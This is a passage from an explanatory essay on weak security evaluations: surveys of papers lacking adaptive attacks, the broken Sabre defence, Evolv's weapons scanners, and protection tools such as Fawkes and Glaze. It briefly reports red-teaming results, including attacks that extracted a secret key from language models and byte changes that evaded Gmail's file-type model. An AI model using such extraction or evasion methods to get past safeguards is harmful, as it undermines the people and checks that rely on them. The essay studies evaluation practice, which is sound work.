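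*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a newer survey, covering all 72 papers in which a language model was essential to the work at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Roughly half the papers study the security of language models, and the rest use them for tasks such as finding bugs. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls, with two researchers reading each paper, and found at least one pitfall in every paper. Arp and Quiring contributed to both surveys, so this one is not entirely independent of the earlier one.

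The pitfall most similar to leaving settings untested is assuming, without checking, that findings from one language model apply to others. The reviewers counted 34 papers (47%) with this pitfall, including 19 where it affected only part of the work and one where they thought it was likely but had not confirmed it.

An experiment by Evertz and colleagues suggests that generalising from one version of a model to another is risky. They gave models a secret key with instructions not to reveal it, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. When they stored each weight of CodeLlama, an open model, in only two bits to save memory, the attacks' success rate rose from 18% to 70%. Readers of a paper that says only "we tested GPT-3.5 Turbo" therefore can't tell which result to expect. Of the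 72 papers, 74% never identified their models precisely.

None of the nine pitfalls concerns adaptive attacks, so the survey doesn't show how often researchers leave them out when testing language-model defences. Other papers give examples. Nasr and colleagues call the use of static test sets "now common practice" and cite eight cases, including documents from xAI and the team behind Meta's Llama models. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) names four defences whose developers tried no adaptive attack. These examples show that the omission happens, but calculating a rate would also require a count of all the papers on the subject.

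There seems to be no comparable count for detectors of machine-written text either. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, instead describe a gap in the usual test, in which researchers disguise the machine-written texts but leave the human ones untouched. In practice, human texts are often altered too, because people run their writing through grammar checkers or paste in odd characters.

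Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on two collections of texts, applying the same alterations to human-written and machine-written texts. When they altered only the machine-written texts, the AUC rose in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration, as if the alterations had made detection easier. When they altered both, none of these gains remained statistically significant.

One detector, for example, scores a text by how predictable its words are. Its AUC was 0.75 on unaltered texts. The AUC rose to 0.996 when Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into only the machine-written texts, then fell to 0.58 when they altered the human texts too. The one-sided test was badly misleading because the detector was separating texts with invisible characters from texts without them. A threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts flagged 98% of the altered ones. The 98% doesn't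 measure how often the detector wrongly flags real writers, because few people would submit text with that many invisible characters, and removing them beforehand restored the normal results.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The table lists the main counts, with each figure giving the share of papers (or of checks) that had the gap.

| Survey | Papers | The gap | Share with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
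| *SoK* | 183 on backdoor defences | No adaptive attacker considered | 42% |
| Kosasih | 48 on detecting cache attacks | Evasion not mentioned | 54% |
| Kosasih | The same 48 | No modified attack tested | 83% |
| Arp and colleagues | 30 applying machine learning to security | Unsuitable threat model, fully present | 17% |
| Arp and colleagues | The same 30 | Unsuitable threat model, at least partly present | Over 50% |
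| Evertz and colleagues | 72 on language models and security | Findings generalised to untested models | 47% |
| Van der Kouwe and colleagues | 50 on systems defences | Flawed or unclear benchmarking | 30% of checks |

Averaging the first three surveys doesn't give a reliable figure for how many papers skip the adaptive attack, because the result depends mostly on the choice of coding rule. Kosasih gives two figures, and so do Arp and colleagues. The average is about 38% with the lower figure from each and at least 58% with the higher.

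The comparison between the two fields depends mostly on whether *SoK* counts papers that discuss evasion without testing it. Kosasih gives such papers a half-filled circle, but *SoK* may well count them as considering an adaptive attacker. If it does, the fair comparison is between 58% of backdoor papers and 46% of cache-attack papers, and the two fields look fairly similar. If every paper in the 58% contains a real test, the fair comparison is with 17% of cache-attack papers, and researchers on backdoors are far more careful.

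The samples also differ. Abad and colleagues read papers from leading conferences, while Kosasih included doctoral theses and preprints, which may not have faced demanding review. Arp and colleagues hand-picked their 30 papers, some of which present attacks instead of defences. Judging three of those 30 papers differently would change a percentage by ten points.

Even a perfect count of the defences that had been tested adaptively would not show how many had survived a serious attempt to break them. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, most of which would have been included in that count.

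### Whether practice is improving

Tramèr and colleagues' count of defences against adversarial examples is the only one with a clear improvement over several years. Adaptive attacks had become standard in that field by 2020. Most of the backdoor papers in *SoK* are more recent, so the practice evidently did not spread to all backdoor research.

Van der Kouwe and colleagues found no clear difference between the papers from 2010 and those from 2015. Their co-author Gernot Heiser had posted a list of common benchmarking mistakes online in 2010, and they concluded that it had too little effect on security researchers.

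Arp and colleagues found that the papers in their sample discussed 22% of the pitfalls that affected them, compared with 16% in the later sample of Evertz and colleagues. These percentages can't establish a trend, because the two teams used different lists of pitfalls and Evertz and colleagues included cases in which they only suspected a problem.

Abad and colleagues found that more authors now report how their defence affects a model without a backdoor, although most still don't discuss it. Their 58% figure for adaptive attackers covers all of 2018 to 2025. Their spreadsheet, which they say is public, records each paper's year and whether its authors tested an adaptive attacker, so anyone could calculate the share for each year.

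## Why authors and reviewers leave the test out

The surveys show how many papers lack a test, but not why the authors left it out. The fullest explanation comes from Carlini, who listed several causes in 2020 after he and his colleagues had defeated thirteen defences. He drew on his own experience in the field, without a survey of authors or reviewers.

### Authors have little reason to break their own work

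Suppose a researcher spends six months building a defence. If she then breaks it with a serious attack, she has a negative result, which Carlini says she can't publish, whereas an attack too weak to break it leaves her with a paper. Carlini doubts that anyone deliberately runs a bad test for this reason. But a strong attack takes weeks, and she will struggle to find the time when nobody requires one and a successful attack would mean she couldn't publish.

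An author may also not know how to build an adaptive attack. Machine-learning researchers mostly learn to make a method work well on typical data, while an attacker looks for a single case where it fails. Carlini thinks the attacker's approach doesn't come easily to people from machine learning. Even a competent team can get the attack wrong, as the team behind asymmetrical adversarial training did.

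*Threats to Validity and Relevance in Security Research* is a list of common mistakes compiled by VUSec, a research group that worked on van der Kouwe and colleagues' survey of benchmarking. The group assumes that most of the mistakes are honest, caused by things like sloppiness or deadline pressure, and admits to having made several itself. It worries that reviewers no longer object to some of them because "everybody is doing it".

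### How weak tests fill conferences with unsound defences

An invented example shows how much authors' own tests matter. Suppose researchers build 100 defences, of which only five do what their authors claim. All five pass their authors' tests, and conferences accept them. The other 95 are unsound, but the tests are weak, so 60% of them pass and their authors submit 57. Reviewers accept 30% of those, or about 17. If the authors instead used strong attacks that only 5% of the unsound defences survive, they would submit about five, and reviewers accepting the same 30% would let through one or two.

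| | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound defences that authors submit | 57 | 4.75 |
| Unsound defences that reviewers accept | 17.1 | 1.4 |
| Sound defences that reviewers accept | 5 | 5 |
| Share of published defences that are sound | 23% | 78% |
| A researcher's chance of a publication | 22% | 6% |

Strong tests greatly benefit readers of published papers, but they cut the chance of publication from 22% to 6% for a researcher who doesn't know whether her defence is sound. If she alone tests strictly, she also gets little credit, because most readers can't tell her careful result from her rivals' careless ones.

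Reviewers could in principle make up for weak tests, but to reach the same 78%, they would have to accept only 2.5% of the unsound submissions instead of 30%, without rejecting any sound ones. Few reviewers would be able to do that just by reading a paper.

Nobody knows the real value of any of these numbers. The assumption that reviewers accept every sound defence is probably too generous, since a sound defence's claims may be too modest to impress them. If they rejected half of the sound ones, only 13% of the defences published with weak tests would be sound.

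### What reviewers can see and what they reward

Carlini thought too few people were qualified to review all the defence papers submitted to the big machine-learning conferences. If a conference receives 80 such papers and 95% of them go to at least one expert, four are reviewed by none. For this reason alone, he expected each conference to accept a few broken defences.

An expert may not find the mistake either. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, point out that a reader who doesn't study the code has few ways of spotting a flawed test. Only half of the 88 papers that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) collected for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* came with public code. Those papers covered attacks against machine learning and defences against them, and came from four leading security conferences between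 2019 and 2021.

Carlini also complains that reviewers reward the wrong claims. A defence that works only when the model stays private and the attacker can send it a limited number of queries would still be useful to some firms, but he says good papers with such narrow threat models never get accepted. As far as he can tell, reviewers want high accuracy under every threat model, and almost any paper that promises this is wrong. Authors therefore have a reason to claim more than they have tested. A proper test of the wider claim would probably show that it fails.

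### How good the evidence for these causes is

Researchers have measured how often papers lack an adaptive attack, how often they use the same few datasets and how often they release code. They don't seem to have measured how much time authors spend attacking their own work, how many reviewers could break a defence, or how often reviewers reject narrow claims. The evidence on those questions is mostly what Carlini and a few others report, and Carlini himself is tentative. When he asked in 2024 why flawed tests were still getting through, he wrote "Honestly, I have no idea", and then guessed that people don't realise how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples.

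The surveys help a little to separate the causes. The difficulty of attacking a defence can't be the whole explanation, because many authors also don't try their backdoor defence on another dataset, which takes no skill at attacking. Reporting how much measurements vary doesn't take that skill either, but it is another common omission in van der Kouwe and colleagues' sample. Lack of time and lack of demand from reviewers fit these omissions better.

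Incentives can't be the whole explanation either. Authors had as much reason to avoid breaking their own defences in 2020 as in 2017, yet by Tramèr and colleagues' count the share who tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none to nearly all. Plausibly, reviewers began to expect one and authors began to supply it. But reviewers can check whether a paper contains an adaptive attack much more easily than they can judge whether the attack is any good. That would explain why so many defences failed even though their papers included one.

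A researcher could test the claim about narrow threat models by comparing how ICLR reviewers scored narrow and broad claims. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers.

Critics of published work face incentives too. According to VUSec, every conference the benchmarking survey was sent to at first rejected it, "often harshly". Its authors gave up and put it online, and a later submission succeeded, but they made it only because colleagues urged them to. This is one case, told by the people whose paper was rejected, and the early versions may have had other faults.

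### The burden of proof

This matters more because readers tend to treat a new defence as sound until someone breaks it. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and the authors' test to its proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing out a mistake in one line, without showing that the theorem is false, but someone who doubts a defence has to produce adversarial examples that fool it, which is harder.

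They argue that the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it, should be that a defence is not robust. A critic would then only have to show that the attack used to test the defence was too weak to support the claim of robustness. For example, a reviewer could object that the attack takes too few steps, and the researchers who proposed the defence would have to respond.

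In practice, a flawed test has been a good sign, though not proof, that the defence fails. Zimmermann and colleagues built a check on the strength of an attack, and the original tests of eleven of thirteen published defences failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks break the other two.

There is a logical reason to put the burden on the defence. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can observe that something is insecure but never that it is secure. He had used a six-letter, lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, which could mean that nobody would ever guess it or only that nobody had guessed it yet. The same uncertainty applies to a published defence that nobody has broken, especially if few people have tried.

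Herley also found that errors get corrected in only one direction, towards more security measures. A successful attack disproves the claim that a measure is enough, but nothing can disprove the claim that a measure is necessary, because that would take a system known to be secure without it. So a firm can always find an argument for adding a detector, but no observation will show that it could safely do without one.

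Researchers in other sciences put most trust in claims that have survived serious attempts to refute them. Herley and van Oorschot complain that security researchers too often look for confirmation instead, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. Running a new defence against a static test set is a good example, at least if the defence's designers already knew the attacks in it.

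Herley and van Oorschot also criticise many attack papers. Showing that a system is insecure is interesting if people believed it was secure, but much less so if they already doubted it. This makes it awkward to shift the burden of proof, because specialists who assume that every new defence is broken learn little when another one is broken in the usual way. Researchers therefore get less credit for breaking it, yet a buyer who doesn't follow the field may still believe the published claim.

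Some people see no problem with publishing a defence first and having it broken later. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. This view has some merit, since much of what researchers know about gradient masking came from breaking published defences. Carlini also accepts that most defences eventually get broken, but he objects to claims that a reader could have refuted with pencil and paper, and he found one at a leading security conference in 2024.

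### Sabre at IEEE S&P 2024

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) describes what happened when he examined it.

Sabre reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. That is impossible, because changes of this size let the attacker turn every digit into the same grey square, so no model can have a robust accuracy above 10%. The paper on error correcting codes had reported the same kind of impossible number. Carlini and his co-authors had twice explained this limit in print.

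Another warning sign was that the model's accuracy was 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. The Sabre team replied that the defence removes noise from pictures, which makes them easier to classify. Carlini answered that an attacker could then do more damage by leaving the picture unchanged than by using the paper's attacks. An attacker is always allowed to leave the picture unchanged, so robust accuracy could not have been higher than 83%.

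He then looked at the code, and the correspondence that followed went through several rounds:

1. The code for the authors' attack replaced the gradient of one of Sabre's steps with an approximation. Athalye and colleagues had introduced this technique for steps with a useless gradient, but Sabre's step apparently didn't need it, and the approximation misled the attack. Carlini changed one line to remove it, and accuracy fell to 0%.
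2. The authors said that they had released incomplete code, and published a new version. It contained a component that the paper had not described, which rounded the pixel values. This time the attack did need an approximation, and the code lacked one. By adding it, again in a single line, Carlini pushed accuracy below that of the baseline, as he reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).
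3. The authors replied that this version also needed a correction before it would work on CIFAR-10, but they didn't describe the correction or send any code for it. Carlini wrote to them six times in six weeks. He then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, which produced no new information. On 6 May, two weeks before the conference, he published his account.
4. In late May the authors sent him new code, with extensive changes that the paper didn't mention. Carlini disabled one line of it, and accuracy was 0% again.

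Sabre also leaves the extra component out of the paper. Its authors said that the component was not fundamental to their method and that a conference paper has limited space. That would be a good answer if Sabre worked without the component, since papers do have to omit many small details, but without it Carlini's first attack reduced accuracy to zero. Either the component was essential and belonged in the paper, or the defence in the paper was insecure. These replies come from Carlini's account, and he was plainly exasperated by the time he wrote it, but his corrections to the code are public, so anyone with the original code can check the most important part. Sabre also deserves some credit for releasing code, since the mistakes would have been much harder to find without it.

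The same conference had accepted a similar paper in 2023. According to one of its figures, an attacker with a budget of 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, succeeded only about 30% of the time, even though a budget of 1 is enough to replace any picture with any other. The paper also claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of a picture would not fool the classifier, although nearly all the digits lie entirely inside that area.

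In both cases the reviewers only needed to know what the budget meant to catch the problem, so the difficulty of designing an attack doesn't explain why they missed it. Carlini concluded that they were either unable to do the job or too overworked to do it properly. He felt bad about saying so, because reviewers are volunteers who often get a stack of papers just after finishing their own. He compared them with a reviewer from another field who is sent a claimed proof of a famous unsolved problem in computer science. That reviewer would be suspicious and ask for an expert, but reviewers of defences often don't seem to realise that they need one. Carlini picked these two papers because they were especially bad, so they don't show how often this happens.

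Correcting them also took a lot of unrewarded work. Several people he respects tried to talk him out of publishing. He estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people could have broken Sabre, and he was surprised that dozens weren't racing to do it. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next such paper at a top security conference before he does.

### Whether real attackers behave like the ones in the tests

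Some researchers think the missing test matters less than Carlini supposes. Apruzzese and colleagues began their work after a 2022 seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no incident in which anyone had used adversarial examples or computed gradients.

They also got data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so people had to decide. Most were simply unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been around for decades.

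A real attacker also usually has to get past more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attempts, such as sending many test messages, and the verdict is delayed. This would hinder a spammer using Lowd and Meek's procedure, which changes one word at a time and needs an answer after each change. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues similarly object that researchers often study a model in isolation when firms use it as part of a larger system.

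The filter in *A Plan for Spam* would have had value even if a determined expert could beat it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue more generally that any attack will succeed with enough resources, so a defence should aim to increase the resources an attacker needs. On this view, a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still useful, because such attackers are more common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see these models' gradients and aren't supposed to be able to query them, so the paper treats simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the practical threat.

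The evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients is weaker than it looks. A company that lets a phishing page through may never learn how the criminals designed it, in which case it can't report the method to a database. The 9,000 pages are also a biased sample, because the detector was uncertain about all of them. If an attacker had used gradients successfully, the detector would have classified the page as legitimate with high confidence, and the page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering "We cannot prove it (yet)."

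Even if they are right, an attacker can still make random changes and keep the ones that help, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes in reply to this argument. A defence that only masks gradients may offer little protection against that. Random guesses often fooled the rounding classifier in the earlier example, although its gradient was useless. And if decades-old tricks still fool a modern phishing detector, its designers have more reason to test it with those tricks, which take very little effort to try.

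The dispute is about which threat model to choose, and a paper's authors make that choice themselves. The ICLR 2018 papers that Athalye and colleagues studied claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, so they can't be excused on the grounds that such attackers are rare. Authors who believe this can limit their claim to outsiders without that access, and then test what a clever outsider could do. Carlini wants conferences to accept papers like that. If he is right that reviewers reject them, people who consider full-access attackers unrealistic have as much reason as he does to complain about reviewers.

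The argument about cost is good when somebody has measured the cost. Suppose a spammer earns a tenth of a cent from each message that gets through. If evading the filter takes $10,000 of work, she has to deliver ten million messages to break even, and many spammers won't bother. If it takes $100, she needs only 100,000. The first filter deters far more people, but a paper could say that either one "raises the bar". The protection also shrinks if one spammer sells the evasion method to others.

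Counting queries, the usual way to measure the effort an attack takes, can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners may have spent much more time thinking, which a query count doesn't measure. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of the 88 papers gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. For most published defences, readers therefore have no figure for how much extra time an attacker would need.

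## When a trusted detector misses what it was meant to catch

Most people who rely on a defence have never read how it was tested. They learned that it works from a product page, a news story or a colleague, usually without the conditions under which that was true.

Fawkes, a free program for hiding from face recognition, took this route in public. It slightly alters people's photographs before they post them, so that a face-recognition system built from those photographs will fail to recognise them later. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, give enough of its history to follow the claim:

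1. Academic researchers built the alterations to fool particular face-recognition models and released the program in July 2020.
2. They promised "strong protection" against unauthorised models in general.
3. The New York Times covered it, and by April 2021 people had downloaded it more than 500,000 times.
4. A user runs the program and gets back a photograph that looks almost the same. She has no access to the models that companies will train on it, so she can't find out whether it worked.

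Buyers of a physical product can at least try it, but they learn little from a small trial. If a weapons scanner misses one gun in twenty, a security officer who walks through it ten times with a gun has a 60% chance of seeing no misses ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$).

### Paying for quality that buyers can't see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, with used cars as his example. In 2001 Ross Anderson applied this kind of economics to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard*, and argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weakness does.

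Suppose a detector that works is worth $40,000 a year to a school and costs its maker $30,000 to supply, partly because serious testing is expensive. One that doesn't work is worth $10,000, since it may still deter someone, and costs $8,000. If a share $q$ of the detectors on sale work and schools can't tell which, the most a sensible school will pay is

$$40{,}000\,q + 10{,}000\,(1-q)$$

If half the detectors on sale work, schools will pay up to $25,000 for one. At that price, the maker of a good detector loses $5,000 on every sale and leaves the market. Schools then realise that only bad detectors are left and offer no more than $10,000. Good detectors stay on sale only if schools believe that at least two thirds of those on offer work, even though any school would pay $35,000 for one it knew was good.

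Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security products are as badly informed as buyers, and calls the result a market for silver bullets. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security measures as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This account probably fits academic defences better than Akerlof's model, in which sellers know more than buyers. Asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, had been tested by its designers with a sensible attack, and they had no reason to think it was defective.

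Prices don't fit the simple model either. A typical contract for the scanners described below costs about five times as much as traditional metal detectors, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Akerlof's buyers offer less because they suspect they may be getting a lemon, but a school that believes the advertising pays full price. An honest maker still suffers, because "catches 90% of knives" looks worse than a rival's "catches all weapons".

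### Weapons scanners in schools

The Massachusetts company Evolv Technology sells a walk-through scanner called Express to stadiums, hospitals and schools. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, and software classifies each object as a weapon or not. Evolv advertised that people could walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets. In June 2022 its chief executive told investors that the scanner would find any weapon carried through it, saying "We won't miss it." The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) quotes him and reports what happened when schools bought the scanner.

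A university-based sports-security centre had tested the scanner at a stadium in Ohio in 2021. Evolv released a 25-page report that made the results look fairly good. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes what that version left out of the full 52-page report. The scanner had caught most guns but missed two very small handguns, and caught only 58% of knives. The public learned this in autumn 2022, after the trade publication IPVM received the full report by mistake. Evolv has said it removed information for security reasons.

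The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* describes a test in which the scanner missed large knives in about ten of 24 walk-throughs. The test was small, but if the scanner really caught 95% of such knives and the trials were independent, the chance of it missing at least that many would be less than one in a million.

The school board in Utica, New York, bought the system for 13 schools in March 2022, months before the full report came out. In October a police officer walked through a scanner twice with his service revolver, and the scanner did not alert. The Intercept reports that the district then raised the sensitivity to its highest level on Evolv's advice, and that the scanner flagged a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. On 31 October a student at Proctor High School carried a knife past the scanner in his backpack and stabbed a classmate several times.

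People in Utica disagree about the cause. The superintendent said an internal investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". A school board member told the local radio station WOUR that the machine's calibration was at fault. In a statement quoted by Good Morning America, Evolv broadly denied the allegations in the victim's lawsuit.

Making the detector more sensitive to knives would also have caused more false alarms, because laptops contain metal too. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint alleging that Utica's officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing and that the false alarm rate was then 50%. (The Intercept reports an increase in sensitivity before the stabbing.) If this rate means that half of the harmless visitors set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning.

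Weapons are also rare, so most alarms are false even when the false-alarm rate is much lower. One Maryland district recorded 250 false alarms for every real one over a school year, so only about 0.4% of alarms were real. Operators may stop trusting such alarms, as Axelsson feared. In a Californian district where students were going back through the scanner two or three times, an Evolv manager wrote that staff needed only to clear the threat "and not figure out what alarmed the system".

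#### What the scanner replaced

The FTC also objected to Evolv's claim that its scanners cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. A saving like that comes from removing people who used to check bags, so a school that believes the claim is left with fewer other precautions. Oak Hill High School in West Virginia used to set up metal detectors when somebody wrote a threat on a bathroom wall. The Japan Times (2022) reports that Evolv's scanners replaced them in April 2022.

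Utica's school district spent another $250,000 to replace the scanners in its high schools, but it couldn't afford to replace them in every school. Staff later found three more knives on students in schools that still had the scanners, each time because somebody had reported them.

The stabbing and the missed knife are well documented, but the claim that older precautions would have prevented the stabbing is a reasonable inference. Metal detectors, or the people running them, also miss weapons. According to Education Week (2026), a student in Dallas walked through metal detectors in April 2024 and shot a classmate later that day, and the school police blamed "human error".

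Other cases are weaker evidence. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school had cameras with gun-detection software but no metal detectors, NewsChannel 5 reports. An injured student is suing the software company, Omnilert, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes his unproven allegation that its marketing gave administrators a false sense of security. Another lawsuit concerns a student's death at a Texas school with Evolv scanners. According to KXXV, it alleges both that the scanners were unreliable and that they weren't working that day. If they weren't working, the case isn't evidence about their detection rate.

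#### The settlement

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's two charges against Evolv. The first was that Evolv made false and unsupported claims about what Express could do. The second concerned the stadium test, which Evolv had advertised as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and had worked with the testers to remove bad results from the report.

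Evolv settled, and the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars it from making claims about detection or false alarms unless it already has reliable evidence for them. The evidence must come from tests that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted researchers who propose defences to carry the same burden of proof. The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not schools that had first run a trial of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners.

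Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, it said that the FTC had challenged only its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products. The order does restrict what Evolv may claim and leave it free to sell the scanner, but the complaint listed weapons that the scanner had missed, which challenges its efficacy in any ordinary sense.

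Many customers remain satisfied. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman quote a school safety director who hopes to buy more scanners and says he confiscated several guns on his first day with them. This fits the stadium test, where the scanner detected guns much better than knives. A school worried mainly about guns might reasonably keep it.

The misleading test behind what happened in Utica was commercial, so no academic paper is to blame. The same would be true of most such cases, including the FTC's later action against Workado, which sold a detector of machine-written text. Even when a product does use a published method, incident reports rarely identify it.

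### Pictures that nobody can protect again

With Fawkes the line from paper to user is unusually direct, because the researchers who published the method also gave the public the program.

A face-recognition system of the kind Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested turns every stored photograph into a list of numbers. Given a new photograph, it finds the stored one with the closest list and returns that person's name. Fawkes alters a person's photographs before they are collected, so that their lists are far from those of unaltered photographs of the same person. A company using such a system chooses its model after collecting the photographs, so the alterations have to fool every model it might later use.

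Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. An ordinary model failed to recognise the tools' users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without protection. The researchers then ran other people's pictures through the tools and trained the model on the results, after which it recognised the tools' users as well as it recognised anyone else.

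A company could also wait for newer models. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only for the one model it had been built to fool. Its makers released a new version in April 2021, which fooled several more models but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted from CLIP, an OpenAI image model that appeared in the same month as LowKey, though the researchers knew of no face-recognition company using CLIP.

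Updating the program didn't protect people who had used the earlier version. One model got every picture wrong when the new version had altered all of a person's stored photographs, but its error rate was only 6% when the old version had altered half of them. The system needs only one good match, so a person's protection depends largely on her least protected photograph. For the same reason, a single unaltered picture removed much of the protection.

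Even a tool that works well today may not last. If each year brought a 20% chance of a model that could overcome the alterations, the protection would have about a one in three chance of lasting five years and a one in nine chance of lasting ten.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that Fawkes has left people less private than before if they would not have posted photographs without it. Those who would have posted the pictures anyway have lost very little. Nobody knows how many people posted only because of Fawkes. People identified by a company or a police force usually don't hear about it, let alone learn that the alteration to their old photographs failed, so the harm is inferred and would be hard to document even if it were common.

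#### Glaze and artists' styles

Artists have a similar worry about image generators, which can learn to copy a living artist's style from a few examples. Glaze, another academic tool, alters pictures so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong style. The alterations can visibly reduce a picture's quality. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, reports that artists would accept fairly large alterations in return for protection because they considered the theft of their style so devastating.

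In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two other protection tools on the work of ten artists. For each artist, they trained an image generator on 18 protected pictures and had it draw ten subjects in the artist's style. Five people then compared each result with one from a generator trained on unprotected pictures. If the protection made no difference, people would prefer the result from protected pictures half the time, and if it worked perfectly, almost never.

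Glaze's own tests implied that a copy made from protected pictures would beat one made from unprotected pictures at most 10% of the time. In those tests, copying failed in 4% of cases with unprotected pictures and succeeded in 6% with protected ones, and the copy from protected pictures should win only when one of those things happens. Hönig and colleagues measured 30% without trying to get round the protection. They had only used a different, widely available training program, so this was a non-robust case like those of the backdoor detectors.

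Cleaning the pictures first with ordinary image software raised the median above 40% for all three tools. When the best of four methods was picked for each picture, people liked the results at least as much as copies made from unprotected art. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the copier got four tries and the baseline got one.

The team behind Glaze had criticised an earlier attack because it was evaluated with automatic scores and worked poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues therefore used human judges, and their best single method did about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%). The judges were paid online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. These workers may have missed differences that an artist would see, but many of an artist's customers would miss them too.

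Hönig and colleagues told the toolmakers before publishing, and Glaze released version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study. An artist can use it on her next painting, but other people may already have copies of her earlier ones with the old protection, and she can't recall those copies. As with Fawkes, the experiments show that the protection fails, but they don't identify an artist who lost work because she relied on it.

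### One weakness shared by every customer

A company that runs its detector on its own servers can repair it for everyone at once, but until then all its users are exposed to the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, the 2025 paper that answered the argument about real attackers, describes such a case in Gmail. When an attachment arrives, a machine-learning model called Magika identifies its file type and sends it to a malware detector for that type. Google has published Magika, so attackers can study their own copy.

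The researchers found that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify its type 90% of the time. The file then went to an unsuitable detector, which was more likely to let it through, and the researchers sent malware over Gmail this way. With help from Google's engineers, they developed a stronger version of the model, which Google put into service. Even an attacker with ample resources who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time.

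Google responded about as well as a vendor can. The case is a demonstration by researchers, so any harm to Gmail's users before the fix is inferred.

A criminal who finds a file that one detector misses can get it into more firms if they all use that detector. Suppose 1,000 firms use detectors that each miss 10% of malicious files. A random file gets into 100 firms on average, whether they share one detector or each has its own. But a criminal can test files before sending them. If she finds one that passes the shared detector, it gets into all 1,000 firms, whereas if the firms have separate detectors that fail independently, a file that passes one gets past only about 100 of the others. The average detection rate is 90% in both cases, so a test that reports only that rate doesn't show the difference.

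### Bypassing one layer

Vendors often reply that nobody should rely on a single detector. Evolv told the Dallas Observer that its technology belongs in "a layered approach to security" with trained people and processes, as one part of a school's safety plan. This is a serious argument, because a malicious attachment that gets past Gmail still has to get past any protection on the recipient's computer, and the recipient has to open it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's layered spam defences, which work on the same principle. A paper that reports a way round one component has not shown that an attacker can break into the whole system.

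How much the other layers help depends on how they fit together. Suppose a scanner misses 42% of large knives, as in the stadium test, and a bag search misses half:

| How the school uses them | Knives that get in |
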